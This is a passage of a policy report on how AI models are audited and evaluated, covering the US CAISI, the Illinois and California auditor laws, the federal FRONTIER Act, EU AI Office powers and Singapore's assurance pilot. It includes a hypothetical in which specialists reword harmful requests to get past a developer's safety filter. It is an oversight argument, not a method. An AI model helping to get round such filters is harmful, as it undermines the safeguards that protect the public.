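For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. CAISI's share was $10 million, about 0.5 per cent of the agency's budget. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press put it at about eight times. The estimates differ mostly because of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The loan raised CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million, but it is a poor basis for hiring permanent experts because it is temporary.

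AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which may affect how many weaknesses each body finds. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI discovered and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. CAISI does have talented staff. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

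CAISI lacks a permanent director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he started. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that officials were concerned about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge of CAISI as well, and was still its acting head in November.

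CAISI's tasks have no basis in statute, so a president can change or drop them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would write them into law and raise the center's budget to $20 million. A broader draft would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the center. The request may well be sincere, but a developer would gain from a respected tester that cannot delay its products.

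### Did CAISI stop publishing?

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo relayed the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd wrote his letter three weeks later. In July, Transformer said the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

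The agency still published two assessments after the June instruction. It released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July and a joint study with AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, updating the joint study on 12 August. So the instruction was either temporary or never covered everything. Both assessments concern Chinese models and include American ones mainly for comparison.

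The published evaluations also seem to cover less. In a September 2025 evaluation, NIST reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. The published findings on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no such measurement, although CAISI was supposed to research the subject under the AI Action Plan and publish its results where appropriate. In a letter of 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary about this omission and the reported ban (Khanna, 2026).

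The pause probably deprived the public of less information about American models than the headlines suggested. The evaluations of American models that NIST lists among the center's output all predate its renaming in 2025, so the public had seen very few of the 40 or more evaluations even before June. No new model assessment seems to have followed the August update, and in November the center's page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as news. By then the Associated Press was right that publication had stopped, but it seems to have stopped in August, not June.

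A private assessor examining a bank's chatbot could save weeks by starting from CAISI's findings on the underlying American model, but cannot use findings that CAISI does not share.

### Since the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. CAISI's mandate, budget and publishing do not appear to have changed since the vote, but turnover has begun among the officials around it. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leaving, according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time*, and the Defense Department's chief information officer will replace him. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director, so another official with a defence background will join the process.

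Members of both parties in Congress have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen House members and plans to help write AI bills and look into the causes of serious incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Democrats are promising to investigate AI companies and that one Democrat is adding audit requirements to an existing bill.

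The White House is conducting its own review. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes a group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. The group's remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards, and how companies report breaches. The recommendations should arrive in early 2027, shortly after the new Congress convenes.

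## Laws that require, license or register auditors

A government can test AI models, and it can vouch for them or encourage others to do so. It can also oversee the people who vouch for them. Many governments do this for cars by authorising private garages to issue roadworthiness certificates and inspecting the garages, but not most of the cars. Illinois and California passed laws of this kind for AI auditors in 2026, and members of Congress have proposed a national scheme.

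### Four legal tools

The most direct option is to require developers to have an audit. Lawmakers can also require auditors to hold a licence, which an official grants only to those judged competent and can later withdraw. Registration is lighter, because auditors only have to give their details and accept certain rules. The law can also reward developers who choose to have an audit, for instance by strengthening their position if somebody sues them.

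Audit requirements and auditor licensing work poorly alone. If anyone may perform a required audit, a developer can look for the most lenient firm, and licensed auditors may have few customers if nobody has to hire them.

Lawmakers also have to decide what the auditor should check. An auditor might check whether a developer obeyed the law, whether it followed its own frontier AI framework, or whether its safeguards are good enough. A frontier AI framework is the document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Because the developer writes this document itself, how reassuring it is to find that the developer followed it depends on what the document requires.

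### Illinois: an audit every year from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The Act made Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Illinois adopted this requirement despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

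The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue, including that of affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. A very capable model trained with less computing falls outside the definition. The act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or by escaping human control.

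A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Leading developers release a model about every two months, so each audit may have to cover about six models.

An Illinois auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Section 10 requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, so the audit also covers whether the company followed its own framework. The subjects include its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using its own models internally.

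The text of the act limits the audit to section 10, although Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley describe it as covering the whole act. The auditor need not check the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours (section 15) or the protection of whistleblowers (section 20), except where the company has made promises about them in its framework.

The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper observes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to the full report. The act also doesn't require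 the auditor to tell officials more than the redacted copy contains, so those who enforce the law may know less than the auditor.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would disqualify a firm that earns large fees from a developer for other work, as Accenture does from Anthropic.

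A developer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more, so the first fine could be cheaper than the audit. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and embarrassment would probably be a stronger deterrent.

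### How a developer could pass with weak safeguards

Suppose a developer's framework classifies a model as dangerous if it completes a simulated attack on a company network in more than half of its attempts. The developer promises to install a filter before releasing such a model, and to show before release that the filter blocks at least 95% of 500 harmful requests written by the developer's own staff.

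The company's next model completes the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so the promise applies. The filter blocks 480 of the 500 requests, or 96%, and the company releases the model. An auditor finds that the framework covers all ten subjects, that the test records are genuine and that the company kept its promise. The company has complied with both the law and its own framework.

A month later, outside specialists try rewording the requests. Within an afternoon they find a wording that gets past the filter almost every time. The safeguard is inadequate against anyone willing to spend that long, but the company broke no promise, because its framework never required a test against people who adapt their requests. The case is invented but plausible, since AISI's testers have got past the safeguards of every system they examined.

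The Illinois auditor may mention such a weakness but does not have to look for one. Section 10 does not require the auditor to test a model, and the recommendations it calls for are about improving compliance.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, which could bring the auditor closer to judging whether safeguards are adequate. If the developer had advertised its filter as reliable protection against cyberattacks, the auditor would have to consider whether that was misleading. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that sincerely trusted its 96% figure might be exempt. A company can also avoid the issue altogether by claiming very little.

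There are reasonable arguments for a first law that does not require companies' risk management to be adequate. California's 2025 frontier law (SB 53) also lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that premature rules could entrench ineffective policies, while disclosure produces evidence for better ones. But the evidence will improve safety only if lawmakers eventually use it to set a minimum standard.

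### California: a register and a credential

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. The text of one law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly rules out such a duty. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the other, said that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", but developers can still choose to assess themselves.

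Under Bauer-Kahan's law, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This is an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Attacking a chatbot to find its weaknesses is probably not a covered audit, so a team could continue to do it without registering.

Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements, and members of the public can report misconduct. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. According to Mondaq, applicants must also list their qualifications and describe their services and procedures. A buyer can therefore look up who an auditor is and what expertise it claims.

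Each audit report must describe its results and limitations, propose remedies for any deficiencies, and state whether the client followed its internal safety standards. As in Illinois, the auditor judges whether the client complied with the law and its own rules. The filter in the example above could also pass this audit.

California's rules on independence are stricter than those of Illinois. They exclude auditors with any business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they bar auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. Accenture's AI business would probably have trouble auditing safeguards it had already tested for Anthropic. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the requirements because they answer to the state's accountancy board. The board would also investigate complaints about their AI audits, although accounting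 and machine learning have little in common.

The other law, SB 813, lets the agency designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). To decide who qualifies, the agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, employ enough technical experts and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. The designation is a voluntary credential rather than a licence, since auditors can work without it.

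SB 813 does not specify what an IVO must conclude about a model. An IVO does not have to audit compliance with state law. Its yearly report to the legislature covers its methods, governance and funding, but need not include findings about any developer.

Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. The amendments collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that private bodies would once have certified models under plans that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have had a commission write minimum compliance standards and stricter "advanced safety standards".

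The final law contains neither the standards nor the presumption. The only remaining reward is that the fact of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But Cooley warns that an audit's findings can become evidence in litigation, which gives a developer that expects bad findings a reason not to commission one. Dropping the presumption was still defensible, because an injured person should not have to disprove a certificate that the certifier could not properly support with the current science.

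### Earlier deadlines and a tougher plan

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the order requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires, and to complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029.

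The order also asked a group of experts to consider stronger measures. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported that these included placing an IVO inside each frontier company for regular audits and having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file with the state.

The resulting recommendations, which Newsom presented in November, would make California's voluntary scheme compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could also order an immediate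 shutdown if a model posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

This would close two of the gaps in the Illinois law. Regulators would see the full findings, and the auditor would apply a public standard as well as the company's own. Whether the auditor could then fail the weak filter would depend on how demanding the public standard was.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. It reconvenes on 7 December 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, as promising to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He did not mention compulsory audits in that statement.

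Virginia has so far only ordered a study. DLA Piper reports that a recent state law, SB 384, directs officials to evaluate the feasibility and likely effects of an IVO scheme.

### The federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large frontier developers to hire IVOs licensed by CAISI. The IVO would audit compliance with the law and assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". An auditor applying this test could fail the filter.

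The draft defines the acceptable level as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model should bring $50 billion in benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of the disaster is 1%, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, because the expected loss is then $100 billion.

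No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 10% chance. Even with a perfect estimate, the auditor would have to weigh benefits that go largely to the developer and its customers against harm to people who may never have used the model. The draft corrects the main omission in the Illinois law, but it leaves that judgement to a private firm hired by the developer. Government should make it instead, because it is accountable to the public.

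The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements, which include independent audits, vary with the size of the developer.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the bill for setting a single public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government would license competing verifiers, let them choose and improve their own methods, and revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable in practice. Letting verifiers choose their methods makes sense while the science is changing quickly. But if developers choose their verifiers, competition may favour the least demanding ones, and the government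 can revoke a licence only after it has discovered the bad work. Fathom also wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

At least one large developer supports compulsory audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed a plan to require third-party reviews.

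Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the package had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

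The main dispute is over state law. The June draft would override state rules on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. The Illinois audit duty could therefore disappear before the first audit. Illinois lawmakers had planned to let a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state one, but only if the federal law required an equivalent independent audit.

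For now, the only national arrangement is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised to commission outside assessments. It includes none of the four legal tools. Because it sets no criterion for the assessments, a company could keep its promise by commissioning a report on almost anything related to safety.

| Law or proposal | Main tool | What the auditor must conclude | Status |
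|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Required audit | Whether the developer complied with section 10, including its own framework | Law; audits from January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Compulsory register | Whether controls required by state law are in place and the client followed its own safety standards | Law; unregistered audits banned from January 2029 |
| California, SB 813 | Voluntary credential, with a small reward | Nothing specified | Law; criteria due by May 2027 |
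| California, November recommendations | Required audit and licence | Whether the developer meets state standards not yet written | Proposal |
| Virginia, SB 384 | None; orders a study | Nothing | Law |
| Great American AI Act | Required audit and licence | Whether the developer complied and its safeguards are adequate | Draft, since split up |
| FRONTIER Act | Required audit and licence | Whether the developer adequately mitigates catastrophic risk | Before a House committee in September 2026 |
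| White House accord | None; a promise | Nothing specified | Signed September 2026 |

### Whether the licensor can go on testing

Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI would license auditors, analyse their reports and continue to test models itself. Kalkar and colleagues would not let a licensing body carry out evaluations.

One danger of having CAISI license auditors is that it would be judging them on work it also does. If CAISI tested a model and missed a dangerous ability, revoking the licence of an auditor who had missed it too would draw attention to CAISI's own failure. Auditors might also copy CAISI's methods because that seemed the safest way to keep a licence, and the government would then pay for two opinions that miss the same problems.

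CAISI could also lose access to models, because under the draft it would still depend largely on public or volunteered information. Developers might share less if a bad result could make their auditor lose its licence and cast doubt on an audit they had already published.

A licensor that never tests anything may be easy to fool. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's safeguards are strong, and CAISI's testers get past them in an hour. The licensor would learn more from that test than from the auditor's description of its methods. Fathom's condition that verifiers should lose their licences if their work fails in practice also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and without independent tests the government might have to wait for an accident.

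CAISI could probably both test models and license auditors if it gave the licensing work to a separate team with its own head. The testers would send that team their findings in writing, and an auditor who lost a licence could appeal to someone outside CAISI. The teams would have to be independent in practice, which is hard to guarantee in a small center with no permanent director. It would also be awkward for CAISI, which has a duty to defend American companies against regulation abroad, to announce that one of them had received a worthless audit.

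### An auditor of auditors

The United States already has a regulator for financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes standards for their audits, inspects samples of their work and punishes firms that break the rules. Listed companies pay for most of its budget through a compulsory fee, and the federal securities regulator supervises it.

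California will have parts of this system for AI. It will register auditors, be able to remove them, and have criteria for designating IVOs. But neither of its laws provides for routine inspections like the PCAOB's, in which inspectors review a finished audit to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The agency can investigate alleged violations, but someone has to suspect a problem first, and the client is unlikely to complain about an audit that was too lenient.

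Cost is an obvious objection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cited an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier and simpler version of the register. By comparison, CAISI's whole regular budget for 2026 was $10 million. A body that also repeated parts of audits would need staff who could work at the auditing firms or the developers, so it would have to offer competitive salaries. Illinois requires large frontier developers to share the cost of administering its act.

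Most people who understand frontier models work for a few companies, so an oversight body could also adopt those companies' views. SB 813 makes some of this influence unavoidable by requiring the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts. The engineers have knowledge that officials need, but they will advise on the criteria for the firms that later examine their employers.

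AI auditing differs most from financial auditing in its lack of detailed standards. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, and an inspector can use the same rules to check the auditor. Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet written a generally accepted standard for how well a frontier model's safeguards should hold. An inspector could check whether an AI auditor had read the right records, tested a fair sample and declared its conflicts of interest. The inspector would have little except a second opinion to check the auditor's conclusion that the safeguards were adequate.

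This is a reason to start with the parts that can work now. An oversight body could catch auditors who skip tests or hide a conflict of interest. Its inspections would also show where auditors disagree, which would help whoever writes the standards.

### A clearinghouse to pay and assign auditors

Even thorough inspection doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please the company that hires it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters. The usual proposal is to put a third party between auditors and developers.

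The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) sets out the fullest proposal. Congress would create a clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards and helps to finance new auditing firms. A developer that wanted an audit would pay the clearinghouse, which would assign an accredited firm. Because the developer would not choose its auditor, the firm could report bad findings without losing its next job.

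The proposal's main weakness is that the fee would be voluntary. The developers with the most to hide could decline to join. The clearinghouse would also depend on the continued goodwill of the developers that joined, so some of the pressure would shift from auditors to the clearinghouse. A compulsory audit on the Illinois model would give developers a reason to take part. But under the Illinois act developers retain their own auditors, so they would have to agree to hire the firm they were assigned.

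The Federation of American Scientists also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. It concludes that private auditors under federal oversight are a better choice than agencies that do their own testing. That may be right, but a federal clearinghouse would be exposed to the same influence, and an administration could help or punish a particular developer through the choice of auditor.

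Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a private fund managed by an independent organisation, partly to ease competition-law concerns about rivals working together. Assessors would have to show experience in attacking models and good security of their own, and would use approved methods that could change with the technology. The proposal also calls for rules covering the whole profession and for the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important work, because funding alone would not be enough.

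California's experts have suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. This would stop developers from choosing their own auditors and would not need a new federal body. The experts also want a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, but the money would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than oversight of auditors. A percentage surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than a cursory one, so if the state wants thorough audits, it would do better to charge developers by size.

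## The European Union, other countries and the international network

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can demand access to a developer's model for testing, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States have no such power. Singapore uses testing to help private assurance firms find customers and develop their skills. Most other governments have an institute whose results are not binding.

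### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. The office may check whether a company complies with the 2024 AI Act if the information the company has supplied is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes that a model can pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Before either kind of evaluation, the office must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

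The AI Act gives the AI Office the power to investigate models, but it does not require a public body to test every model before release. AISI usually examines a model because it is about to be released. The AI Office can examine one only if the paperwork is incomplete or there is a concern about risk, so a model can go on sale in Europe without any public body having tested it.

When the office does test a model, it can ask for much more than voluntary testers usually get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect this summer, lists source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that host it. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can see, a level of access that METR has at Anthropic only by invitation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what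 the testers do, while voluntary testers who run secret tasks on a company's servers often have to trust the company not to look.

A legal right to test models has limits when most of the developers are American. If the Trump administration blocked foreign testers, as it did earlier in 2026, the Commission could fine the companies or keep their models off the European market, but it still could not test those models.

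### The scientific panel and the outside experts

The AI Act also creates a scientific panel to support enforcement. *Article 68* requires its members to have expertise in AI and to be independent of every AI provider. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 experts in June 2026. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, but the office decides whether to evaluate it.

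The Commission may hire independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and it may appoint members of the panel directly. An expert who supported an alert could therefore be the one who tests whether it was justified. The Commission can easily avoid this by choosing someone else, but the rules do not expressly require it to.

The rules on commercial ties require the Commission, before appointing an expert, to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have recent agreements with frontier developers. Such agreements do not automatically disqualify an expert, but the Commission could exclude many of the people who know most about testing these models if it applies the rules strictly. If it applies them leniently, evaluators who regularly work for developers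 will also work for the regulator.

Developers may object to an expert they consider unqualified or biased, but they cannot choose a replacement. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or whose security is inadequate. This is better than the arrangement in Illinois, where developers hire their own auditors.

### From a test result to a penalty

An evaluation by the AI Office can have legal consequences. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by Springlex, lists the measures the Commission can request, from reducing a risk to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Under the act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

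The Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It may do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law. The second condition may add little in practice, because the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a very dangerous release would suggest that the developer had not done so.

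Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can also see the documents behind the findings, subject to protections for other companies' secrets. AISI does not need such a procedure because nobody loses money as a direct result of its tests.

The European arrangement has two drawbacks. First, the threat of a fine may make developers' engineers less candid with the AI Office than they are with AISI. Second, the Commission judges whether industry codes are adequate, runs the evaluations and imposes the penalties. Kalkar and colleagues would separate those roles. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, but judges are better placed to review the procedure than to decide whether a cyber test was sound.

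The AI Office does not certify that a general-purpose model is safe, even after testing it. It can find that a company broke the rules, or decide to take no action. A developer that advertised a decision to take no action as European approval would be making a claim that the Office had not made.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers can show how they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. A developer that signs up agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, as well as testing it internally.

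The code allows two exceptions. A developer needs no outside evaluator if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. It may also go ahead without one if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal because qualified evaluators are scarce.

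According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the European code requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. These requirements concern the quality of the measurement, so an evaluator could meet them without examining whether the company kept its promises. The Illinois audit, by contrast, concerns the company's compliance.

Following the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that a product that meets the standards complies with the matching legal requirements, unless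 they have evidence that it does not. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is kept up to date.

### High-risk systems follow a different route

The AI Act treats models and their uses separately. A bank's loan-scoring system is "high-risk" because of what it does, whether it runs on a frontier model or a simple formula. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

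In some cases, a notified body performs this check. Notified bodies are assessment organisations that member states have designated and reported to the Commission. Among the sensitive uses the act lists, which include hiring, credit and education, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve notified bodies, so the provider of the loan-scoring system performs the check itself.

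AI inside regulated products follows the law for the product. European medical device law requires a notified body for most diagnostic software, so software for finding fractures on X-rays would normally need one. The Omnibus makes clear that including AI in a product does not automatically require an outside assessment where product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead.

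These rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties of model developers went ahead.

| Rule | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
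| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Systems already on sale by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using older software that nobody has assessed against the AI Act.

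The standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management for providers of AI systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals with how a company should manage its work, which is easier to agree on than how well its product must perform.

There is also a shortage of assessors. The Omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under product law assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. Assessors who want to continue will need designation under the AI Act, so the temporary permission gives them time to apply but does not end the shortage.

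### Where the Commission tests and certifies

The Omnibus brings the two European routes together for many AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. It gives the AI Office sole supervision of these systems and makes the Commission responsible for any third-party assessment they need before sale.

Suppose a large developer builds a face-recognition service on its own model, and no exception in the law leaves the service to a national authority. The Commission could evaluate the model, be responsible for the service's assessment, and later fine the developer if the service broke the law. If the assessment had missed a serious fault, the Commission would have to investigate a product it had allowed onto the market.

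This arrangement has a practical advantage because the staff who understand the model can use that knowledge to judge the service, while national assessors might struggle to get the same information from the developer. Still, it would be safer to give assessment and enforcement to different teams and let the assessors publish their reasons. The Omnibus calls for enough permanent technical staff at the AI Office, without which any separation would be mostly nominal.

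### Singapore pairs companies with testers

Singapore first focused on the people who use AI. In 2023, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) set up the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that develops free testing tools and brings companies together to improve them. One tool, Moonshot, includes many public benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute researches testing and represents the country in the international network.

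In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair chose the risks that mattered for a real application, designed tests and ran them. The government did not set a pass mark, and the results had no legal effect.

The foundation's report on the pilot, published in May 2025, drew four practical lessons. Testers had to start from the particular use, because they could not tell from a general list of AI risks what could go wrong in a hospital or a bank. Hardly anyone had suitable test data, so people had to write realistic and awkward cases, often with help from AI. Checking intermediate steps helped to find the cause of a failure, which could stay hidden when testers looked only at final answers. Finally, testers needed language models to grade large numbers of answers,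 but had to compare those grades with human judgement.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* similarly argues that tests should reflect a system's purpose and how people actually use it. IMDA's starter kit for testing applications, which NAAIMES cites, illustrates this with software that screens job applicants. An employer may care most about recall, the share of strong candidates the software finds, or about precision, the share of selected candidates who are strong.

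Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are strong candidates. One program selects 300 people, including 95 of the strong ones, so its recall is 95% and its precision is about 32%. Another selects 80, including 70 strong ones, so its recall is 70% and its precision is about 88%. Even with perfect measurements, a tester can't say which program is better until the employer decides whether it matters more to find strong candidates or to screen out weaker ones. Neither recall nor precision measures whether the software treats men and women equally.

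In July 2025 the foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also accepts AI agents. "Sandbox" here mainly means a supported setting in which a company and a tester can work on a real product, though in other countries the word often means temporary relief from regulation.

Britain began with a code of ethics and professional skills, while Singapore ran a pilot that gave assessors applications to test. The pilot is good evidence about how to test an application. It is weak evidence about how safe applications generally are, because the 17 organisations volunteered and companies with something to hide probably did not.

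### Six other countries

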